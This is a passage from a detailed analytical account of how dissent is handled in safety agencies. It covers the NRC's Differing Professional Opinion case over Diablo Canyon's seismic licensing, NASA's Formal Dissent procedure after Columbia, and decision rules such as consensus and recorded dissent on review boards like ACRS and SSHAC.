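Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. His case is unusually well documented because a campaigner at Friends of the Earth requested the agency's records. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* includes Peck's 2011 technical memo, his emails and the review schedule.

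The plant's design took three earthquakes into account. The operating basis earthquake has a peak ground acceleration of 0.2 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), and the safe shutdown earthquake has a peak of 0.4 g. The third is a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported new estimates for three other local faults. According to Peck's memo, earthquakes on these faults could shake the site at 0.60 to 0.68 g, at least one and a half times the peak for the safe shutdown earthquake.

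PG&E had compared the new estimates with the stronger shaking it had already studied for the Hosgri fault. Peck considered this the wrong comparison because the Hosgri calculations used more lenient assumptions. For the reactor coolant loop, engineers assumed 4 percent of critical damping in the Hosgri calculations, but only 1 percent for the safe shutdown earthquake. Damping is the share of the shaking energy that a structure absorbs, and assuming more of it lowers the calculated stress. The Hosgri calculations also left out a simultaneous rupture of a coolant pipe. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri test but fail the test for the smaller safe shutdown earthquake.

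In February 2011 Peck recommended enforcement action. Later that year PG&E asked the NRC to amend the licence so that the Hosgri analysis would define the safe shutdown earthquake. Peck thought approving the request would have settled much of the problem, but the NRC asked PG&E to withdraw it after seeing how far the analysis departed from the agency's standard criteria. Peck then filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report, which the NRC (2014) later released. In his view, the agency responded by explaining why it made no sense to hold the plant to its existing licence and did not address his specific points.

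Peck filed the DPO on July 19, 2013, after leaving the plant to become an instructor at the agency. In his *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the staff's actions had been inconsistent with the regulations and the plant's licence. The program manager accepted it on July 31 and sent it to Eric Leeds, director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. Leeds got the case because Peck was disputing positions that Leeds's office had taken.

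By late August, Peck still had no panel and wrote that he had begun to think the DPO "had been lost in the system". He objected to one proposed member, who worked in the same division as the expert behind the agency's position. By Peck's account, that expert had also been the main contributor to the answer to his non-concurrence, and had made allegations against him to the Inspector General, who cleared him. The agency then proposed someone else from the same division. Peck pointed out that the problem was the same, but accepted the panel on the understanding that the expert would take no part in the review.

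He also had to explain that the dispute was about what the NRC must do when a plant no longer meets the terms of its licence. He told the program manager that it was "really not about seismic technical issues" and that he assumed all the earthquake estimates were correct. He told the panel that PG&E had neither shown that the equipment would still work nor obtained an exemption, and that the plant should therefore stop operating.

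The decision was due on November 29, 2013. The executive director approved four extensions, for reasons that included a government shutdown, staff leave, the complexity of the issue and slow information from PG&E. Leeds issued his decision on May 29, 2014, 302 days after the agency had accepted the case. That is more than 200 business days, so the decision would also have missed the longer 2023 goal. New Times, a local newspaper, reported that the panel had ruled against Peck. He appealed on June 23, and the executive director decided the appeal on September 9, within the time allowed. New Times' *Solid Ground* reported that the agency published its response the next day. The whole case took nearly 14 months.

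Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) accused the NRC of suppressing Peck's report for more than a year. The agency's instructions did restrict access to the file while the case was open, as they would have for any DPO, so the slow review also delayed publication. However, Friends of the Earth obtained the DPO and posted it while the NRC was still considering the case, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, which also argued that Peck was right.

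Peck's own account was milder. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. A version in *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* (Santa Barbara Independent) adds that the case involved no immediate or significant safety issue, but that running a plant outside its design limits erodes the margin of safety. His 2011 memo was more worrying because it warned that equipment might not work after a safe shutdown earthquake. These statements are compatible if he meant that nobody had shown the equipment would work, rather than that it would fail. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position when they could not prove that the O-rings would leak.

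Peck got a panel, some say in who sat on it, and an answer from the head of the agency's staff, but someone in the office he was challenging made the first decision.

### Filings that changed a decision

Some dissenters have won, including one employee in the 2000 audit. The first panel rejected the employee's view, and all its members reported to a director who disagreed with the employee. The employee then filed a formal DPO, and a second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. The audit does not name the employee or the technical issue, so an outsider cannot check whether the second panel was right. The two panels may also have differed in expertise or in the evidence they saw. Still, the case is the clearest sign in either review that the choice of panel members can decide the outcome.

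The case also shows a drawback of the 2002 reforms. The review panel was right that two full rounds wasted time, but this employee won in the second. The first panel should now be more independent than this employee's was, because its chair normally comes from another office. If it still reaches the wrong conclusion, the filer has to persuade the executive director or the Commission, who can choose whether to ask for another independent review.

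The 2002 reviewers found two filings that had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions" and recommended awards for both employees. They proposed letters of commendation for five others. Two out of 47 is probably a minimum, because the reviewers were looking for people who had not yet been properly recognized, and six other filers already had been. The reviewers also left out the names and the details of the decisions. Public accounts of the program therefore contain hundreds of pages on Peck's unsuccessful challenge and only a sentence or two on each success.

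A filing can also have a smaller effect, such as prompting follow-up work. In the 2008 case about closing a safety issue, the employee appealed Leeds's decision. But Leeds assigned follow-up work within about a month and added more in July 2009, before the executive director had ruled on the appeal. That may matter more than the formal result to an employee who mainly wants someone to look into a problem.

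### Both programs in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors, published recommendations for both the DPO program and the non-concurrence process. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) bases them on a closed workshop and interviews with former NRC commissioners, executives and staff. Participants valued the DPO program, and one former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. But participants also complained that cases sometimes took years and that the agency had historically given every DPO the same weight, whatever the risk.

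Lutz and Cole mainly advise matching the effort spent on a DPO to the safety significance of the issue. Their model is a procedure that lets NRC inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's licence once they have found that it matters very little for safety. The inspectors write down their reasons and can return to the question if new information appears. Lutz and Cole also want managers to narrow each DPO at the outset and find out what the filer wants, since some people only want their view on record.

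Peck's case would be a hard one for this approach. His complaint was about a plant's licence, and he later said that it involved no immediate or significant safety issue, so a manager might have closed it early. That would have saved a great deal of work but left his question unanswered, and he thought the same question could arise over flooding or emergency cooling at any plant.

The workshop's membership also matters, because most of the former posts that Lutz and Cole list are those of commissioners or managers, and only one is an engineer's. Such people know the burden a DPO places on the agency, but are more likely to have answered one than to have filed one. Some described the delays from a manager's point of view, saying that cases dragged on because managers "aren't technical enough to quash staff".

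Some of what Lutz and Cole recommend was already in place. They suggest that filers confirm a summary of their concern, as objectors do in the non-concurrence process, but they cite the 2015 directive. The 2023 version already requires the panel to seek the filer's agreement, and it also provides for rapid resolution and for panels of fewer than three people. The March 2026 revision fits their advice, but they report that the NRC was working on new guidance and a tool for rating safety significance before they published.

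Meanwhile, the number of decisions that staff might dispute has grown. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to overhaul its rules and organisation. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on September 18, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings and changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They wrote that the agency had completed its reorganisation. One proposal would replace the requirements to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a basic principle of radiation protection, with fixed thresholds.

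Murray and Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, gave the agency 15 days to hand over every non-concurrence and DPO about these changes, and management's answers. Congress therefore still expected both programs to help put staff objections on the record.

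## NASA's Formal Dissent procedure after the Columbia accident

The NRC took nearly 14 months to decide Michael Peck's case. NASA often has less time, because a launch is weeks away or a crew is already in orbit. Under its Formal Dissent procedure, the two sides take their disagreement up the hierarchy together, one level at a time, until someone settles it, without an expert panel. NASA adopted the procedure after the Columbia accident, in which engineers had asked for pictures of a damaged wing and did not get them.

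### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell from it how bad the damage was. The Defense Department had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for such pictures. On January 17, the head of the group that studied launch film made the first request to a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. On January 21, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, made the second by phone to a shuttle manager at the Johnson Space Center. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the strike, made the third the same day.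 He emailed a manager in his own engineering directorate to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

The first two requests led to informal calls to the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, heard about them on January 22. She looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and had the request cancelled. She later said she had never found out who wanted them. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On January 24, the Mission Management Team heard a short oral summary of his team's analysis. The summary left out most of the uncertainty and concluded that the strike was not a safety problem. Columbia broke up on February 1 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

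The board thought that sending Rocha's request up the engineering line, instead of through the mission's own chain of command, had hurt its chances. Shuttle managers took it for something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. Managers also wanted proof that the pictures were necessary, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that proof. As with Challenger, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

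Pictures of the damage might not have saved the crew. The board asked NASA to study whether a second shuttle could have reached Columbia in time. The study found that a rescue would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight. Because they did not, they had no chance to consider a rescue.

### Technical authority

As its main remedy, the board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and for every waiver to them. The board also wanted NASA headquarters to fund this authority directly and wanted the authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023).

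NASA first planned a system of warrants, modelled on the Navy's submarine safety program, in which named engineers would hold authority over a technical area, outside the programs' control and budgets. It then adopted something closer to Goddard's existing practice, with project management, engineering and safety as three separate lines that balance one another. Hyde and colleagues describe the aim as "healthy tension". They approve of the Goddard model, as might be expected since they work there.

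The result is technical authority, a line of officials who oversee programs without answering to program managers. The rules are in NPR 7120.5, NASA's requirements for space flight programs, which NASA (2024) reissued as an interim directive in December 2024. The three branches cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Each official's authority comes from the Administrator, the head of the agency, through a chain of written delegations. Officials at a NASA center stay on that center's staff, and its managers sign their performance appraisals. The officials sit on the program's control boards, rule on requests to waive technical requirements, and can raise a Formal Dissent themselves.

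Independence matters because a program manager has promised to deliver something on schedule and within budget. An engineer whose salary and appraisal depend on that manager has a reason to keep quiet, and the manager has a reason to want that silence. The Columbia board had found that shuttle safety staff relied on the shuttle program for their funding. The reform also made the engineering line an official route for disputes with a program. Rocha's request looked optional in 2003 because it went through that line, but a chief engineer now has standing to take such a dispute to the program's managers.

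The separation is incomplete. A program or project manager must agree to the appointment of the engineering authority who will oversee the work. NASA counts money from a mission directorate, one of the headquarters divisions that run the programs, as independent funding if it reaches the center in a way that nobody can use for influence. This is a looser standard than the board asked for. Most working engineers hold no technical authority, so they have to persuade someone who does, or go to the program manager or their own center's managers.

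### Launching STS-121 over two objections

NASA made its best-known decision against a recorded dissent before it finished writing the procedure. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank but missed the orbiter. Engineers removed the long foam ramps it had come from but kept the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that cover the brackets holding pipes and cables to the tank. These could also shed foam.

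At the flight readiness review for the next mission, STS-121, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety and mission assurance, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go". They wanted NASA to redesign the ice/frost ramps first. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He accepted that foam might damage the orbiter, but reasoned that the crew could inspect the heat shield at the International Space Station and wait there for a rescue shuttle if they couldn't repair the damage. He also argued that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and that the schedule pressure would create other risks.

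Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and the procedure had no step beyond Griffin. They said in a joint statement that they still thought the ramps should be redesigned, that they did not see a threat to the crew's safe return, and that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". The two sides therefore mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether to risk losing the orbiter, and probably the shuttle program with it, which an Administrator is entitled to decide.

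Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. One safe flight is weak evidence of who was right, since a flight with a serious risk of an accident will usually still end safely. The procedure differed greatly from that of January 2003 because this time the person with the power to stop the flight knew who objected and why. But the objectors were two of the most senior technical officials in the agency, with direct access to Griffin, so we can't infer from their case how an engineer of Rocha's rank would have fared.

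Less than nine months later, Scolese signed the rules that gave everyone else a similar way to dissent. They took effect on March 6, 2007, as part of revision D of NPR 7120.5 (NASA, 2007).

### Which disagreements qualify

NASA called the new procedure "Dissenting Opinion". Its training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), cite the Challenger accident and the refusal of requests for images of Columbia as the reasons for the procedure.

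Under NASA's Formal Dissent procedure, someone who hears a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and dissent formally. The second option lets an engineer accept a decision without pretending to agree or starting a formal dispute. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, an engineer should not dissent formally if they would say "I disagree but I can live with it" or merely think another design would be better.

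NASA's governance handbook, NPD 1000.0C, sets the test for a formal dissent (NASA, 2020). The disagreement must be serious, meaning that the dissenter thinks the decision works against NASA's interests and is important enough for more senior managers to review soon. The dissenter must specifically request the procedure and give a clear and sound rationale; "vague or unyielding opposition" does not count.

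The individual decides whether an issue is important enough for a formal dissent, as NASA's early guidance made explicit. This avoids one weakness of the NRC's programs, in which an official screens each filing for eligibility, but it leaves the whole burden of judgement on the engineer. NASA also warned engineers in its slides that a dissent "is a big deal!", and some people will take that as a reason to choose the middle option.

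NPR 7120.5 lists safety, engineering, medical, acquisition and accounting issues as suitable subjects for a Formal Dissent. Contractors have to follow the rules only to the extent their contracts require.

### From the joint statement to the Administrator

Under NASA's rules, once someone dissents, the two sides write a document together. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely effects, and each side's recommendations. A representative of each view approves the document, and the other affected parties concur. It then goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that.

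The most distinctive part of NASA's procedure is that both sides must sign one account of the dispute, whereas at the NRC an employee writes an objection and managers answer it. According to NASA's early guidance, other programs had found that writing the issue down made it less personal and sometimes settled it before it went higher. A joint statement would have helped with Columbia, where the Mission Management Team got a summary that left out almost all of the engineers' doubts. But joint authorship rules out anonymity in practice, and a junior engineer must negotiate the text with a manager who has just overruled them. The rules do not specify who decides if the two cannot agree even on the facts.

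When time is short, the parties can present the same material orally, with every affected organisation attending, and complete the paperwork afterwards. A dispute during a shuttle flight would have followed this procedure.

The early guidance gave an example of a dispute that starts over one element of a spacecraft, such as an engine. The dispute moves up level by level, and program managers and technical authorities meet at each one.

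| Who tries to resolve it | Who is told in advance |
|---|---|
| Project manager and project chief engineer | The program level |
| Program manager and program chief engineer | The head of the mission directorate and the chief engineers at headquarters |
| Head of the mission directorate and NASA's chief engineer | The Administrator |
| The Administrator | |

NASA explained that notifying the second level of management lets those managers step in and prepares them to rule quickly if the dispute reaches them. Notification also makes it harder for one manager to withhold a dissent. Under this procedure, Ham's superiors would have known about the dispute over the pictures, and she would have known who had requested them.

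At each level, management enters its decision in the program's record and gives it to the dissenter and the managers who were notified of the dispute. Anyone who overrules a lower-level decision, or rejects a dissent that can still be appealed, has to explain this to the dissenter and to those higher up. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled the case, can appeal to the next level and eventually to the Administrator.

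NASA's program rules and governance handbook set no deadline for any of these steps, while the NRC has a target in business days for each stage of a DPO. The NASA documents also don't provide for publishing the file, which is one reason outsiders know much more about the NRC's disputes than about NASA's.

The technical authorities run the procedure day to day. Hyde and colleagues tell them to look for people who may disagree with a decision, to warn the program manager that a formal dissent is possible, and to mediate. If someone files a formal dissent, the technical authorities guide that person through the procedure and make sure the record is complete. "Churn" is the seminar's term for what happens when people neither drop a disagreement nor file a formal dissent. Most often, managers have accepted a risk but the argument continues. On this view, a formal dissent helps the program because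 it forces a decision. Each of the three speakers presented an example of a formal dissent. One concerned the XRISM X-ray telescope, so the procedure is also used outside crewed flight.

The companion engineering rules, NPR 7123.1, state the principle behind the Formal Dissent procedure. The current edition requires communication that lets people at every level "raise concerns without fear of adverse consequences" and makes the engineering technical authority responsible for ensuring that programs consider risks (NASA, 2023). Engineers may not sacrifice rigour to schedules and budgets, although the agency may "consciously and deliberately" trade technical risk against both. If the two documents conflict, the governance handbook takes precedence.

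### Whether work stops in the meantime

A program usually does not have to wait for a formal dissent to be resolved before it acts, though the parties should settle the dispute first if possible. A program manager who believes it is in the program's best interest can proceed "at risk" while the dissent is still moving upward, even when the dissenter is a technical authority. The manager must tell the next level of both the program and technical authority lines. According to NASA's slides, those officials should know beforehand that the program is going ahead because they will have to judge the dispute.

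This works well for most engineering decisions. If a project orders a valve over an engineer's objection and the engineer later wins the appeal, the project loses only the price of the valve. But an appeal that succeeds after liftoff is worth very little, because a launch cannot be undone.

Two other rules limit the danger. First, the responsible technical authorities must formally concur, on the technical merits, with any decision that accepts a remaining risk to safety or mission success. Where people's lives are at stake, those who will take the risk, or their official representative, must also consent, along with their managers. NASA's text does not specify what happens if an authority withholds concurrence and the manager wants to go ahead, so it is less clear how this rule fits with the power to proceed at risk. Second, the chief of safety and mission assurance can, "in an extreme case",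 suspend any operation that poses an unacceptable risk. The 2007 guidance stressed that the dissent procedure did not reduce that power. It is much closer to a veto than a dissent is, but only that official and the official's delegates hold it.

### The review that led to a new name

In February 2017 NASA began an internal assessment of whether technical authority still met the Columbia board's intent, and managers considered the results in April 2018. According to *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the memo that records their decisions, the original proposal would have narrowed the scope of formal technical authority. After comments from across the agency, the managers left the scope unchanged. They also kept independent funding, but told the chief financial officer to work out the minimum number of positions that needed it and to look for gaps and excesses.

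The assessment team had also wanted guidelines for when an ordinary disagreement should become a formal one. At the time, NASA called an ordinary disagreement a "dissenting opinion" and a formal one a "Dissenting Opinion", so the two terms sounded the same in a meeting. The managers chose instead to explain to staff the existing route for dissent, add a faster one where appropriate, and have senior leaders reaffirm that they wanted openness.

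A smaller team from the three technical authorities then worked on the details. On June 18, 2020, Stephen Jurczyk, the associate administrator, announced the outcome in a memo to the heads of all NASA centers. NASA (2020) renamed the procedure "Formal Dissent" because the old term suggested that a dissent "could be based on something other than data".

The team had also proposed letting each center decide the dissents that arose there. NASA's leaders rejected this because it would have broken the principle that anyone can take a dissent to the Administrator. They adopted a compromise that lets a center director ask for a quick decision from a mission directorate or from the top of the agency. The aim was partly to stop dissents "from lingering too long", which suggests that some had. Jurczyk also told each center to keep a list of its formal dissents, with the status of each and how far it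 had gone, whereas auditors had twice found that nobody at the NRC could say how many dissents there were.

The reason for the new name is somewhat questionable. Rocha's team was asking for pictures because it lacked data, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger from the cold. A manager who expects every dissent to come with data could have turned both of them away. The handbook more sensibly asks for a clear and sound rationale, and "we do not know how badly the wing is damaged, and we could find out" is a very good one. Much therefore depends on whether managers follow the handbook's wording or the memo's.

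### Starliner and Artemis II

Two recent decisions about crewed flights tested these arrangements. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first crewed test. The capsule leaked helium, and several thrusters failed during the approach. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether it could bring them home. Boeing was confident that it could. At a briefing in August, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said that hearing everyone out could slow the agency down, and linked the practice to what had gone wrong before Challenger and Columbia. On August 24 NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts stayed in orbit until the following March.

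On that account, dissent worked, because doubts about the thrusters reached the people deciding and they chose the more cautious option. NASA's investigation was more critical. Jared Isaacman, by then the Administrator, released it in February 2026, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and blamed leadership as well as hardware. The agency said that disagreements over how to return the crew had broken down into unprofessional conduct while the astronauts were still in orbit. Disputes like that may make people slower to speak up next time, even when the decision is good.

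The Artemis II dispute was about the Orion capsule's heat shield. When an Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed trip around the Moon in 2022, charred material had broken away from the shield in more than a hundred places, NASA's inspector general reported in 2024. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. In December 2024, it announced that Artemis II would fly four people with the heat shield already on its capsule and return on a different path through the atmosphere.

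The most prominent critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist. He had left the agency, so he could not use Formal Dissent. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to review the evidence with NASA's engineers. Afterward, Olivas supported the flight and Camarda did not. The crew returned safely in April. As with STS-121, that outcome is consistent with either side's estimate of the risk, unless Camarda's side thought failure was likely.

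### The 2025 employee letter

In July 2025 NASA employees tried to use Formal Dissent on a much larger matter, the White House's proposal to cut the agency's budget by almost a quarter and shut down 19 working science missions (Science Friday, *NASA Employees Protest Cuts In Formal Dissent Letter*, 2025). On July 21 a group of current and former staff published *The Voyager Declaration*, addressed to the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy. They quoted the definition of a Formal Dissent and wrote, "This document constitutes our Formal Dissent."

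Daleo's *NASA Personnel Warn of ‘Dire’ Consequences of Proposed Cuts* reported that more than 280 people signed the letter. Splinter's *‘Catastrophic Impacts’* counted 131 named and 156 anonymous signers when the letter came out. The organisers told Splinter that almost all were current staff.

The signers listed seven dissents. Six were about closing missions that Congress had funded, cutting research, losing staff, leaving international projects, cancelling contracts and grants, and ending programs that supported the workforce. The seventh was about changes to the technical authority system, which managers had suggested at a town hall meeting in June. The signers wanted any change to serve safety and not "future budget cuts". They also described a culture of organisational silence that was turning the agency away from the lessons of Columbia.

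The dissenters had a stronger case than one might expect that the procedure covered their concerns. The handbook allows dissent on "issues of any nature", including institutional ones, and the test is whether a decision is in NASA's best interest. They said they had gone straight to Duffy because the issues affected the whole agency and he, as interim Administrator, was the last step in the chain of technical authority.

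The rest of the procedure fits this case badly. It needs two identifiable sides who can write down the facts they agree on, and it is hard to see who would have negotiated that text for 287 people, more than half of them anonymous. It relies on a higher level of management to overrule a lower one, but the budget proposal came from the White House and Congress would decide on it, so even a sympathetic Administrator could have granted only part of what the signers wanted. Hyde and colleagues also say that a formal dissent requires a decision already made, and some of these cuts were still proposals. Finally, the two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the country should spend less on science, so joint facts and a technical rationale would do little to settle that question.

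NASA's public reply did not follow the procedure either, under which a dissenter should get a documented decision. Spokesperson Bethany Stevens answered the safety criticism by saying that "NASA will never compromise on safety", as Scientific American reported.

The signers may have wanted the label partly for protection, since the handbook promises "no suppression or retribution" for differing views. They had reason to worry about retribution, as Scientific American also reported that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had suspended more than 100 employees who signed a similar letter, although the director of the National Institutes of Health, where over 480 had signed one, said he wanted to foster respectful dissent. The promise is not limited to technical dissent. But if managers associate the procedure with political protest, an engineer worried about a valve could find it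 harder to use.

The complaint about technical authority differed from the other six in that it concerned safety, the Administrator had the power to act on it, and a named engineer could have submitted it separately through the procedure.

In May 2026 NASA reorganised, and its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer while continuing to oversee the center directors, according to Ex Terra's *NASA Reorganizes Mission Directorates to Speed National Space Policy Goals*. Engineering authority passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator, then to the chief engineer and on to the center directors. Because Kshatriya now holds two of these positions, an engineer's appeal has one fewer independent reviewer on its way up.

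Other parts of the reorganisation may help. According to ExecutiveGov, the mission directorates now report directly to the Administrator. This should keep the chief engineer further from the programs' schedules than the double title suggests. The agency also plans to fund the centers' basic capabilities separately from their current missions, according to Eos' *NASA Announces Realignment Toward Human Spaceflight*. That would make center engineers less dependent on the programs they review. Some details of the dissent procedure may have changed since the 2024 version of NPR 7120.5, which NASA's list of directives shows was extended only to January 31, 2026, while a new revision awaited approval.

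## Consensus, votes and minority views in safety review boards

The NRC's two programs and NASA's Formal Dissent procedure begin when someone objects to a decision or a draft. But boards make many safety determinations, and their members may disagree before either exists. The board's decision rule largely determines what happens to that disagreement.

### Five reviewers and one limit

Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that a system will fail. Four put it at 1 percent and the fifth at 20 percent. The organisation accepts a chance of up to 2 percent.

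The median, or middle estimate, is 1 percent, so the system passes. The mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 20) / 5 = 4.8 percent, so it fails. The geometric mean, which gives extreme values less influence, is the fifth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 20, or about 1.8 percent, so it narrowly passes.

The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be correct. If the fifth reviewer gets a weight of *w* and the other four share the rest, the average is 1 + 19*w* percent, which exceeds the limit when *w* is more than 1/19. So a board that approves the system is in effect giving the fifth reviewer less than about a 5 percent chance of being right. The board may have good reasons for that, but it should record them.

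A board could use any of four rules to reach its decision.

| Rule | Result for the five reviewers | What the record normally shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No approval unless the fifth reviewer agrees | Full agreement, or a refusal |
| Consensus without a vote | Approval if the fifth reviewer stops objecting | An agreed text, often without the objection |
| Majority with recorded dissent | Approval by four to one | The decision and the fifth reviewer's reasons |
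| One decider with advisers | Whatever the decider chooses | The decider's name, and the advice if someone keeps it |

Consensus leaves less of a record of reviewers' views than a vote or a written minority view. If the minutes of a five-person board read "consensus: acceptable", a later reader cannot tell whether all five agreed or four agreed and one gave up, or whether the fifth had misread a graph or knew about a crack that nobody else had seen. The silence at the end of the Challenger teleconference was just as hard to interpret.

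### Go and no-go at NASA

Before a launch, NASA holds a flight readiness review, at which the teams responsible for each part of the mission confirm that it is ready (Kohut and Cohen, 2013, *Getting to “Yes”*). In 2024, Ken Bowersox, the head of NASA's space operations, said that representatives of the NASA centers and the technical authorities hear the mission's status, discuss special topics and then answer a poll, Time reported. For shuttle launches, hundreds of people attended the review and about 20 senior officials voted (Kestenbaum, 2006, *Safety Concerns Won't Ground Next Space Mission*).

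NASA can launch without a unanimous readiness review, as it did with STS-121 despite two "no-go" votes. A no-go vote can move the decision up to someone more senior, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, said he voted no-go partly for this reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. He recorded his decision not to appeal in a handwritten note, Spaceflight Now reported. NASA made the review documents public, so outsiders could see the objection and who had overruled it.

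For missions under its Launch Services Program, which buys rockets for uncrewed spacecraft, NASA switches to a unanimity rule just before liftoff. It polls the launch team about five minutes before launch and needs a "Go" from every party to enter the last part of the countdown. After that point, nobody can waive a mandatory launch constraint. Unanimity works well here because there is no time to argue about reasons, and NASA can usually try again another day.

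The two-day readiness review for Artemis II ended in a unanimous vote in March 2026, Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. Outside critics such as Charles Camarda did not have a vote.

An earlier independent review of the heat shield is more informative because two of its members at first opposed flying the shield as built. The review's leader, Paul Hill, said that the team argued "sentence by sentence" until everyone accepted every conclusion, according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. Hill said that the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers persuaded the two members.

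If Hill's account is right, consensus worked as its supporters hope, because the majority could not outvote the two doubters and had to answer them. But Hill was describing his own team's work, and requiring everyone to accept a text also tempts people to choose vaguer words. A unanimous report doesn't normally explain what changed the doubters' minds, which might be the most useful thing for an engineer planning the next flight to know.

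### Added comments at the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC's commissioners, decides by majority and records dissent. Under ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), a majority of the members present can decide an ordinary matter, but a major decision needs a majority of the current membership. On a ten-member committee, six members could hold a meeting and four of them could settle an ordinary matter, but all six would have to agree on a major one. Any member can propose that a matter is major. The chairman rules if there is doubt, and the committee can reverse the ruling. A chairman who strongly favours one side of a controversial item should let the vice chairman preside.

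The committee gives its views only in letter reports, which it normally writes in public session. A member who disagrees with a letter's conclusions must first try in good faith to persuade the others. If that fails, the member can write additional comments and send them to the committee's staff by the Wednesday after the meeting. The staff show the comments to the other members, who can endorse them, and then attach the comments and any endorsements to the letter. The letter then goes to the commissioners or the executive director, and to the public unless the law restricts it.

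The endorsements are a good idea because they let the commissioners see whether an objection has one supporter or four. The deadline is also short, so a dissent delays the letter by days at most. A weakness is that the written comments come after the meeting, so the majority may settle its own text before reading the full argument.

Members can attach comments only if the committee writes a letter. If it decides not to, a member who thinks this leaves a safety concern unaddressed can send personal views to the commissioners or NRC staff. The member is expected to tell the chairman and cannot use committee resources to prepare the technical content. This route may matter more now because Executive Order 14300 requires the committee to focus its licensing reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues, so it will probably write fewer letters on other subjects.

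Dissenters do not have to pretend in public that they agree, but they should not undermine the committee's position or reinterpret it. The wording in the bylaws is "The right to disagree does not imply the right to reinterpret." This keeps the advice clear even when the vote is split. Open dissent is easier to allow because the committee only advises. The commissioners can read both views and choose between them, whereas a board that gives orders has to settle on one.

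### The SSHAC method

In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, each studied the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both used expert panels, and their results differed significantly, according to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) explains that such disagreements had led to disputes over how much shaking a plant's design should allow for. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI therefore sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out a better way of using experts.

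The committee's guidance, which the NRC published in 1997, distinguishes four things that "consensus" can mean:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert believes in the same probability distribution for an uncertain quantity.
3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents them as a group.
4. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the whole scientific community.

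The committee aimed for the fourth kind, which it thought was potentially the easiest to reach. People who disagree about earthquakes can still agree on how many of their colleagues hold each view. The five reviewers, for instance, might never agree on a chance of failure, but they might agree that out of every 100 qualified people, 95 would say 1 percent and five would say 20 percent. The mean would then be 1.95 percent, just inside the limit. If ten would say 20 percent and the other 90 would say 1 percent, the mean would be 2.9 percent and the system would not meet the limit.

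In the most elaborate version of the method, a small team of facilitators runs a series of workshops. Advocates of competing models explain and defend them, while panel members act as evaluators who must consider every model, including those they dislike. Listeners should be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, even if they disagree. Panel members first estimate the quantity themselves, then estimate what the whole community would conclude if everyone had seen the same evidence. In the committee's trial workshops, tracing disagreements to their sources showed that some were unintended.

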